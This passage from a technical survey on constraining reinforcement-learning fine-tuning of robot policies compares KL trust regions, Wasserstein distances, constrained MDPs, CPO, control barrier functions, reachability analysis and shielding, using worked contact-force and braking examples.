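$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \ln\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_j^2\right).$$

The means are missing from the second formula, so a policy can keep all of its entropy while its average action moves anywhere.

Applying the 0.01-nat limit to the divergence from a fixed reference, the base policy, would solve the problem. The probe could then never sink more than 0.28 millimetres below its original target, and the force on this surface could not exceed 34 newtons.

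### Averages that hide rare states and actions

Contact is often a small part of a task. Suppose the probe touches the surface in 1% of training steps and the algorithm limits the average divergence to 0.01 nats. If the policy stays the same in the other 99% of steps, its divergence in the contact steps can reach 1 nat. That corresponds to a shift of 2.8 millimetres, which produces a force of 161 newtons if it is downward. If the fine-tuned policy then spends a quarter of its time in contact, the average divergence over the states it visits is 0.25 nats, 25 times the limit.

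Changing one early decision can also change which states a robot visits afterward. For example, a mobile robot might choose between an empty aisle and a crowded one at the start of a 200-step trip. The base policy takes the crowded aisle 10% of the time. Fine-tuning raises this to 90%, perhaps because the route is shorter, but leaves the action probabilities in all later states unchanged. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats for the choice of aisle, but averages only 0.009 nats per step over the trip. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend instead comparing occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits. These differ greatly in this example because the robot is now among people on most trips.

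Averaging over actions can also hide a change. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) observes that the KL divergence can be small even when a rare action has become far more probable. If an action's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the divergence is 0.0095 nats with the old policy first, the order TRPO uses, so a limit of 0.01 nats permits this hundredfold increase. With the new policy first, the divergence is 0.036 nats, which exceeds the limit.

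A strict bound of 0.01 nats would rule out all of these changes, but it is hard to enforce because a robot with cameras can encounter far more states than anyone can check.

### Limits on a generator's noise

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned flow-based policies by keeping the generator fixed and learning which noise to feed it. By the data-processing inequality, a KL limit on the noise also limits the KL divergence of the actions. For a deterministic generator, they prove that among all noise distributions that produce a given action distribution, the one closest to the original noise diverges from it by the same amount as the actions diverge from the original policy's actions. A KL limit on the noise therefore has the same weaknesses as any other KL bound on actions.

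The physical effect of a change in the noise depends on the generator. Shifting the mean of standard Gaussian noise by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 nats. If one unit of noise moves the probe by 2 millimetres, a downward shift produces the same 70 newtons as before. If one unit moves it by 6 millimetres, the force is 170 newtons.

A generator can also switch abruptly between two ways of doing a task. Suppose it sends the arm to the left of an obstacle when the noise is below 1.5 and to the right otherwise. The base policy then goes right in about 7% of attempts. Noise values of 1.4 and 1.6 are close together but put the arm on opposite sides.

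Some methods limit the size of each noise coordinate, which restricts a policy much less than limiting the KL divergence. A policy that always supplies the same noise vector can satisfy a size limit, although its divergence from Gaussian noise is infinite. In the experiment where a real arm touched the table, Lu and colleagues used 32 noise coordinates, each limited to between −5 and 5. Standard Gaussian noise in 32 dimensions typically has a length of about 5.7, but this limit allows lengths up to 28. The generator may never have produced a sensible action from such long vectors.

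### Errors in the predicted value

A KL bound permits both harmless and harmful changes to a policy. Within that bound, fine-tuning moves the policy towards actions with a high predicted value. If the critic overestimates the value of a dangerous action, much of the permitted change can go towards making that action more common.

Dong and colleagues analyse this problem in the first lemma of their TRQAM paper. Let $Q$ be the true value of each action and $\widetilde Q$ the critic's estimate, which is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The two corresponding policies reweight the base policy as follows:

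$$\pi_Q(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}, \qquad \pi_{\widetilde Q}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,e^{\beta \widetilde Q(a)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the values affect the probabilities. The lemma states that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_Q \,\|\, \pi_{\widetilde Q}) \le 2\beta\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi_Q, \pi_{\widetilde Q}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{2\beta\varepsilon} - 1\right),$$

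where TV is the total variation distance. The proof is short. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ changes the weight of each action by a factor between $e^{-\beta\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$. Dividing by the sum of the weights, so that the probabilities add up to 1, can contribute another factor in the same range. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities therefore lies between $e^{-2\beta\varepsilon}$ and $e^{2\beta\varepsilon}$ for every action. Taking the logarithm gives the KL limit, and subtracting 1 leads to the limit on total variation.

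Suppose the base policy presses gently or hard with equal probability. The true values are 0.05 for gentle and −0.05 for hard, but the critic swaps them, so each estimate is off by 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, the critic's values lead the robot to press hard 73% of the time, when the correct values would lead it to press gently that often. With $\beta = 30$, it presses hard 95% of the time, and the divergence from the base policy is about 0.5 nats. That is the same as the single budget that Dong and colleagues tried across all of OGBench, so even a strict bound at that level would permit the change.

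Dong and colleagues call the effect exponential amplification, but the exponential growth is in the upper limit and not necessarily in the behaviour. In the example with $\beta = 30$, the limit on total variation distance is about 201, while the actual distance is 0.905. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative once $\beta\varepsilon$ passes 0.55.

Experiments by Dong and colleagues give better evidence that the danger is real. On a simulated task of moving a can, the training loss of QAM, which keeps $\beta$ fixed, rose above $10^{20}$ and its success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero, while TRQAM remained stable. They also prove that the divergence from the base policy never falls as $\beta$ rises, so a KL budget indirectly limits $\beta$, but the critic still determines the direction in which the policy moves.

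Lu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulation. When they removed the noise limit from one critic-based method, its best success rate fell from 93.4% to 32.0%. The noise drifted further from its starting distribution, and the highest values used to train the critic stayed above 1, the task's maximum return.

Errors in the reward can cause harm even when the policy barely diverges from the base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence. For example, suppose that under the base policy, a faulty sensor reports a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least 10 to the average and gives a divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the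 probability of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure avoids this problem because it is bounded. With a light-tailed reward, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. But the result about heavy tails also applies to damage. A KL bound limits how often serious accidents happen. If the damage from accidents is heavy-tailed, the bound does not necessarily limit the average damage, because a slightly higher chance of an extreme accident can raise the average a great deal.

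### Changes in the surroundings

A change in the surface can raise the force even when the policy is unchanged and the KL divergence is zero. The original probe presses 0.4 millimetres into the surface. If the surface is 1 millimetre higher and the policy does not detect the change, the force rises from 20 to 70 newtons, as it did when fine-tuning lowered the probe by the same distance. If the surface is instead at its original height but ten times as stiff, the force is 200 newtons.

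A person who walks into the robot's workspace creates the same problem. An arm that swings quickly through a space that was empty throughout training becomes dangerous when someone stands there. If the cameras do see the person, both policies are in a state that the training data did not cover, and nobody has measured the divergence between them there. Even if the bound held in that state, it would only keep the fine-tuned policy close to a base policy that never learned to avoid people.

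The ceiling on accident rates does not cover this case either, because it assumes that both policies run in the same environment. If the base policy's accident rate was measured in a workspace that people never entered and the fine-tuned policy runs in an occupied one, the divergence between the two sets of trajectories is infinite, and the ceiling rises to 100%. No limit on changes to the policy can prevent this, because the change is in the environment.

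### Measuring physical distance instead

The obvious response to the probe example is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that includes physical distance, usually the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The designer chooses how to measure the distance between two actions. If it is measured in millimetres, the probe's 1-millimetre shift gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 millimetre, however noisy the policy is.

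Other proposals still compare probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues favour the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_a (P(a)-Q(a))^2/Q(a)$, which increases more than KL divergence when a rare action becomes much more likely. For the action that went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it gives 0.98, compared with a KL divergence of 0.036. Trivedi and colleagues use the overlap $\sum_a \sqrt{P(a)Q(a)}$, which is 1 for identical policies and falls towards 0 as they separate. The measures compare as follows on the probe.

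| Measure | 1 mm down, noise of 2 mm | 1 mm up, noise of 2 mm | 1 mm down, noise of 0.2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.125 nats | 0.125 nats | 12.5 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.28 | 0.28 | 72 billion |
| Overlap | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Contact force | 70 N | 0 N | 70 N |

Only the Wasserstein distance is independent of the noise, and none of the measures distinguishes a downward shift from an upward one. A finite bound on KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) prevents the fine-tuned policy from taking any action that was impossible under the base policy, but an overlap of at least 0.99 allows such an action to reach a probability of 2%. A Wasserstein bound doesn't rule out such actions either, because the measure works even for distributions with no actions in common, which its supporters consider an advantage.

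Comparing the states that policies visit helps with the aisle problem. Laidlaw and colleagues achieved a higher true reward with penalties on occupancy measures than with penalties on action distributions in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the frozen base policy and one that exploited a flawed reward. With the KL divergence, however, no strength did so in any of ten runs in two of the four gridworlds. In those runs, a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the real improvement.

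Unlike a KL bound, a Wasserstein bound directly limits how far the mean height can move in millimetres. If the bound is 0.8 millimetres in every state, the mean height can move by at most 0.8 millimetres. A probe that executes its mean and starts at 20 newtons then stays at or below 60 newtons, provided that the surface does not move and its stiffness does not exceed 50 newtons per millimetre.

The guarantee is weaker for a policy that keeps its noise, because the Wasserstein distance is an average. A limit of 0.1 millimetres allows 1% of the actions to shift by 10 millimetres. The average force would rise by no more than 5 newtons, but a probe that starts at 20 newtons would reach 520 newtons in those 1% of cases. Small displacements also add up if each action is a movement relative to the current position. A hundred steps that each go 0.1 millimetres too far put the probe 10 millimetres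 off target, unless later actions correct the error.

Published algorithms mostly use looser versions. *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) limits the average Wasserstein distance over the states the old policy visits, so large changes in rare contact states remain possible. *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (Terpin, 2022) extends such trust regions to continuous actions like those of a robot arm. *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tested a Wasserstein trust region, but went back to measuring the shift of the mean in standard deviations, which performed better but gives up the physical units.

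Most of this research aims at faster learning. *Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, criticises KL for ignoring the geometry of the action space, which can make updates inefficient. Song and colleagues illustrate their method with a gridworld where a player can move left, move right or pick something up. They set the distance between left and right to 1 and all other distances to 4. The policy can then switch from left to right in several states in a single update, and it learns faster than with a KL limit. If a person were standing on a robot's right, switching from left to right would be the dangerous change, even though these distances treat it as a small one.

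The cost function must therefore reflect the machine and its surroundings. A change of 0.01 radians in a shoulder joint moves the hand of a one-metre arm by 10 millimetres. The same change in a wrist joint 10 centimetres from the fingertips moves them by 1 millimetre. Zhu and colleagues suggest a kinematic distance for manipulation, which would account for this difference but would still assign the same cost to pressing down and lifting off.

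A designer could go further and base the cost on the increase in contact force. Calculating it requires the position and stiffness of the surface, and someone still has to decide how much force is acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that explicit constraints only shift the difficulty from writing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. This objection is serious when the goal is as broad as good traffic flow or when nobody has foreseen the hazard. The probe, however, has a specific constraint of 60 newtons. Once the designer has a model that predicts the force, limiting the force directly is simpler than limiting the distance from a base policy that may itself press too hard.

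## Theory: what explicit safety constraints guarantee

An explicit constraint, such as a 60-newton limit on a probe's contact force, directly restricts a physical quantity that a KL bound does not. A limit on the average number of violations per attempt requires little more than a way to record them, but it permits some violations. A limit that holds at every moment gives a much stronger guarantee but requires an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings.

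### Budgets on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a safety cost to the usual reinforcement learning problem. The aim is to find

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $c$ is the safety cost of a step and $d$ is the budget. The cost might be 1 for every step in which the force exceeds its limit, or the number of newtons above the limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

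Most algorithms turn the constraint into a price. They train the policy to maximise the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ after each update:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. TRQAM adjusts its own $\lambda$ in the same way, but there the price is on divergence, whereas here it is on physical violations.

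The multiplier $\lambda$ can take a while to settle. Suppose a shortcut past the edge of a table earns 3.2 more units of return than a longer route but adds 5 units of safety cost, while the longer route adds none. The budget is 1 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The policy prefers the shortcut as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.64. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ rises to 0.4 and then 0.8, and the policy switches to the longer route. The cost is now below the budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per update until the policy prefers the shortcut again. If the policy adapts fully between updates, training ends up repeating a cycle of one policy with a cost of 5 and four with a cost of 0. The average cost equals the budget, but one policy in every five has a cost of five times the budget.

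*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that adjusting the penalty for violations during training guarantees that the policy satisfies the constraint only once training has converged. In the paper's simulations, starting with a very high penalty multiplier of 1,000 kept a simple point robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return. A fixed penalty was also unreliable. With a weight of 1, a simulated four-legged robot accumulated very large safety costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

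Several methods try to steady the multiplier. One treats the update as a control problem and also reacts to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact best response jumps between zero and the largest allowed value. The method in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids these jumps, and it met its budget for average cost in all six test settings. Other methods learn a separate multiplier for each state, but according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural network can then over-penalise safe states near a hazard.

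### What an average can hide

A policy can stay within its budget for average safety cost and still have severe accidents. Suppose a robot arm completes 99 attempts with no safety cost and crashes on the hundredth, with a cost of 100. Its average cost is 1 per attempt, the same as for an arm that has a harmless cost of 1 every time.

An expected-cost budget $d$ gives some protection against severe accidents. If costs are never negative, the probability of a total cost of $m$ or more is at most $d/m$, by Markov's inequality. A budget of 1 therefore limits crashes with a cost of 100 to at most 1% of attempts. To limit them to one in a million with the same budget, the designer would have to give each crash a cost of a million.

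Discounting weakens this protection. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at the end of a 200-step attempt counts only 14% as much as one at the start, so the budget allows about seven times as many crashes at the end.

Other constraints limit the distribution of the total cost $C$ instead of its average. A chance constraint requires

$$\Pr(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon,$$

so the cost may exceed the limit $\ell$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts. A tail-risk constraint limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts:

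$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \min_\eta \left(\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - \eta)\big]\right).$$

An almost-sure constraint requires the probability of exceeding the limit to be zero. The table applies each constraint to the arm that crashes once in 100 attempts, with $\ell = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$.

| Constraint | Requirement | Result for this arm | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
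| Expected cost | Average cost of at most 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Chance | Cost above 10 in at most 5% of attempts | 1% | Yes |
| CVaR | Average of at most 10 in the worst 5% of attempts | 20 | No |
| Almost sure | Cost never above 10 | 1% | No |

A chance constraint does not depend on how bad a violation is. If the crash had a cost of 10,000, the arm would still meet the chance constraint, but its CVaR would rise to 2,000. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint with the same $\ell$ and $\varepsilon$.

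Strict limits are hard to check from data. If the true probability of a violation is 1 in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 attempts contains no violations at all 37% of the time. Tangri and Calliess show that estimates of both the violation probability and CVaR become unstable as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Their alternative uses only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. When $\mu$ is below $\ell$, Cantelli's inequality gives

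$$\Pr(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}.$$

For the crashing arm, the mean is 1 and the variance is 99, so the inequality gives an upper limit of 55% on a probability that is actually 1%. The method would therefore reject this arm even though it meets the chance constraint. That caution is useful when estimates are poor, but it leaves fewer policies to choose from.

A state-wise constraint applies the limit to each step instead of the total. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy such limits with high probability. Testing cannot completely rule out a violation, so almost-sure guarantees have to come from a model of how the robot moves.

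### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, combines a cost budget with a KL trust region. Each update solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\ & \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \\
\text{subject to}\ & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \\
& \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.
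\end{aligned}$$

The states come from the old policy $\pi_k$ and the actions from the candidate $\pi$. $A$ is the same advantage as in TRPO, and $A_C$ is its counterpart for future safety cost.

The trust region keeps the cost estimate accurate. The exact change in cost is

$$J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi,\ a \sim \pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big],$$

which requires states from the candidate policy. Like TRPO, CPO uses the old policy's states instead. Achiam and colleagues prove that this introduces an error of at most

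$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_k)\big],$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' actions in a state. The number $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which gives CPO's worst-case bound:

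$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a KL step of 0.01 nats, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.01^2} \approx 14$$

discounted cost units. If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step, a robot that is always unsafe has a discounted cost of 100. A policy with a budget of 1 could therefore reach a cost of 15. With $\epsilon_C = 0.1$ the excess would be 140, which is more than the largest possible cost, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Keeping the excess at 1 when $\epsilon_C = 0.01$ would require a KL step of about 0.00005 nats.

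The bound is loose because it combines several worst cases. It applies the largest cost advantage to every state, and it allows each small change in the actions to push the robot further into states the old policy rarely visited. The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, the square of the horizon, reflects this second assumption. Pinsker's inequality adds further slack. After a typical update, the excess cost is much smaller than the bound, and in the simpler simulated tasks CPO kept the cost almost exactly at its limit. But the bound leaves out errors in the estimated costs and advantages, so the actual excess could be larger than the bound.

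The amount by which the cost exceeds the budget does not build up over successive updates, because each update compares a fresh estimate of the cost with the same budget. This is an important advantage over a KL limit with a moving reference, which lets small changes add up.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to oscillate around its budget and overshoot it. Its cost estimates are noisy, and the constraint has no effect until the policy is already close to the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, builds the budget into the divergence. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the unused parts of the budget before and after an update, one version adds to the KL divergence a multiple of

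$$\frac{m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{new}}} - 1 - \ln\frac{m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{new}}}.$$

If 10 units of the budget are unused before an update, the term is 0.31 for an update that leaves 5 and 0.07 for one that leaves 15. It grows without limit as the unused budget approaches zero. The term is larger for changes towards danger, whereas the measures compared in the previous section give the same value for pressing down as for lifting off.

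If C-TRPO started from a safe policy and could calculate this divergence exactly, no update would exceed the budget. In practice it has to estimate the costs, and errors can take the policy over budget. The algorithm then updates the policy only to reduce the cost until it is back within budget. *TRC* (2023) instead combines a trust region with a limit on CVaR, which addresses the weakness of average costs but still relies on estimates.

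### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function applies to the robot's state at every moment, whichever policy proposes the actions. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set as the states $x$ in which a chosen function $h(x)$ is zero or positive. They assume that the robot moves according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $u$ is the action and the dot means rate of change. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state has an available action that satisfies

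$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition lets $h$ decrease quickly far inside the safe set but not at all at the boundary.

For example, suppose a gripper is $x$ metres from a wall, and the action is its speed $u$ towards the wall. With $h = x$ and $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the condition becomes $u \le 2x$. The gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but only at up to 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. After $t$ seconds, its distance from the wall is at least $e^{-2t}$ times the starting distance, so it never reaches the wall.

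A safety filter can enforce the condition by solving a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

This is a quadratic program, which can be solved quickly and has an explicit formula when there is only one constraint. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second towards the wall at a distance of 10 centimetres, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2. It does not change a command of 0.15 or any movement away from the wall. The guarantee does not depend on the policy, so the gripper would not touch the wall even if the fine-tuned policy had infinite KL divergence from the base policy.

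The result does depend on the equation of motion. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. If the gripper moves towards the wall 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded, the filter guarantees only that it goes no more than 5 centimetres past the wall's surface. A designer who knows that the excess speed will never be greater than this can compensate by moving the boundary 5 centimetres back from the wall.

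Another assumption is that the filter acts continuously, whereas a computer updates its commands at intervals of $\Delta t$. When $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$ for a constant $\alpha$, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove for a simple model with direct control of velocity that

$$h(x_k) \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h(x_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}.$$

The last term allows for the curvature of $h$ between updates and disappears as the interval shrinks. It is zero for the gripper and its flat wall. The result still requires $\alpha\,\Delta t \le 1$, and an action chunk can break this condition. If the filter checked only the start of a 0.8-second chunk, a gripper 10 centimetres from the wall would be set to move at 0.2 metres per second for the whole chunk. That speed would carry it 16 centimetres, so it would hit the wall. The filter therefore has to check each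 step within the chunk.

### Braking distance and delay

The gripper example assumes that the arm can change its speed instantly. Real motors limit its acceleration, so an arm that is not touching anything may already be moving too fast to stop in time. An arm moving at speed $v$ with a maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 1 metre per second, with 5 metres per second squared of braking, that is

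$$\frac{1^2}{2 \times 5} = 0.1 \text{ metres}.$$

If the obstacle is at distance $D$, a suitable barrier function is

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

During full braking, the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant and the arm remains in the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) use the same braking-distance term in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* to keep a car in its lane when its sideways acceleration is limited.

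A delay between measuring the distance and applying the brakes adds to the distance required. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the arm travels another 0.1 metres before it starts to slow down, for a total of 0.2 metres. The barrier function becomes

$$h = D - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $\tau$ is the delay. A filter that ignored the delay would command full braking 0.1 metres from the obstacle, and the arm would arrive at its full speed of 1 metre per second. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites separate theory for controllers with delayed inputs.

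Overestimating how hard the arm can brake is also dangerous. If the motors could manage only 4 metres per second squared, an arm with no delay that started braking at 0.1 metres would hit the obstacle at 0.45 metres per second. The stopping distance also grows quickly with speed. At 2 metres per second, with the original braking and delay, the arm needs 0.6 metres. The formula assumes that the obstacle stays still. At 1 metre per second, the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, including the delay, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 0.45 metres in that time.

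Ames and colleagues (2019) generalise the braking calculation. The designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h$ as the smallest margin the robot would have during that manoeuvre, starting from its current state. For an arm moving in a straight line, this gives the formula above. For a complicated machine, a simulation can estimate $h$, but the calculation becomes demanding as the number of joints grows. The resulting safe set can also be smaller than necessary, since a robot that cannot brake in time might still be able to swerve.

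### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability considers every possible manoeuvre, so it finds the largest safe set that the robot's limits allow. The designer specifies a margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative when a violation occurs. The value of a state is the smallest future margin under the best possible policy:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

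If $V(s)$ is negative, no policy can prevent a violation. An arm moving at 1 metre per second, 6 centimetres from an obstacle, has a positive margin, but if it cannot swerve and needs 10 centimetres to stop, its value is minus 4 centimetres. $V(s)$ also differs from the cost in a CMDP because it uses the minimum margin over time. A CMDP sums costs and averages them over attempts, so safe attempts can offset a crash, whereas a single negative margin makes the minimum negative regardless of what happens at other times.

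Traditional methods calculate the value on a grid of states. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so even ten values for each would require 100 trillion grid points. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that many tools with formal guarantees could not handle such systems, and describes the learned approximations researchers have developed since.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use an approximation of this kind to fine-tune VLAs. They train a safety critic to satisfy

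$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The method follows the task reward where the critic's value is high enough and trains the policy to recover safety elsewhere.

Even a perfectly trained critic can miss some dangers, because the formula averages over possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a state with a value of 1 in 99% of cases and to an unavoidable crash with a value of −1 in the other 1%. The average is 0.98, so the critic can rate the action as safe. Discounting causes a similar error. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash, where it drops to −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state gets a positive value if the crash is at least 69 steps away. This error matters little for an arm that can stop in 0.3 seconds, but it could matter for a machine that can't stop a movement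 it started long before the danger appears.

A trained critic also makes prediction errors. Tayal and Nambi take their safety labels from a vision-language model that rates camera images, and they report experimental safety results without claiming a formal guarantee. Their critic shapes the policy during training, and no filter checks the policy's actions afterwards.

### Shielding

A shield blocks any of a policy's actions that would make a violation possible. In the classic version, an algorithm uses a model of the environment to find the states from which the robot can always avoid an accident, and the shield blocks any action that could take the robot out of those states.

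Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, replace the model with a learned critic that predicts the lowest future cost after each action. The robot carries a running budget for expected cost. When the proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield adds some probability of the action that the critic considers safest. They prove that, if the starting budget $x_0$ is large enough for the critic's own prediction, the expected cost is at most

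$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2 cost units, and an error of 0.1 allows 20. Unlike the CPO bound, this one does not require the policy to stay close to an earlier version. But $\Delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, and nobody can measure that for a robot with cameras.

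This kind of shield also has the weakness of average costs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem whose budget is 0.5. The best policy within that budget takes a risky action half the time, for an average cost of 0.5, whereas a classic shield would always block it. The learned shield's flexibility would be useful if the cost represented wear on a gearbox, but the classic shield would be better if a cost of 1 represented hitting a person.

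### How the guarantees fail

The methods differ both in what they guarantee and in what can make the guarantee fail.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | Average cost within budget after convergence | Unfinished training, errors in measured cost |
| CPO | Average cost within budget plus a calculated excess after each update | Errors in estimated costs and advantages |
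| Chance or CVaR constraint | Limited probability or average severity of bad attempts | Too few violations in the data |
| Control barrier function | Safe state at every moment | Unseen obstacles, wrong dynamics, delay, weaker motors than assumed |
| Exact reachability | Safe state at every moment, with the largest possible safe set | The same errors in the model |
| Learned reachability critic | No formal guarantee | Prediction errors, averaging over rare outcomes |
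| Shield with a learned critic | Average cost within budget plus a calculated excess | A larger critic error than assumed |

Like the KL ceiling on accident rates, the methods that limit averages or probabilities assume that the environment stays the same. A barrier function can handle a new environment only if the robot detects what has changed.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that AEGIS, a barrier-function filter for VLAs, prevents the end-effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm, from hitting an obstacle. The proof assumes that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and encloses all of it in an ellipsoid. A vision-language model selects the single most critical obstacle, and the software then discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the obstacle's centre to remove errors. If the points are spread evenly along a 30-centimetre rod, this discards those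 on the last 3 centimetres at each end, and the ends may then lie outside the ellipsoid. The theorem does not cover the elbow or forearm. It also assumes that the filter can set the hand's velocity directly, so it does not account for braking distance.

Contact tasks need a different safe set, because a barrier based on distance would stop the probe from touching the rubber. A designer could use $h = 60 - F$, where $F$ is the predicted force in newtons. If the filter assumed a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, it would allow the probe to press 1.2 millimetres into the surface. If the surface were actually ten times as stiff, the force at that depth would be 600 newtons. A force sensor would reveal the error, but the probe would keep moving until the filter responded. At 10 millimetres per second, a 10-millisecond delay would add 0.1 millimetres of depth and 50 newtons of force on the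 stiffer surface.

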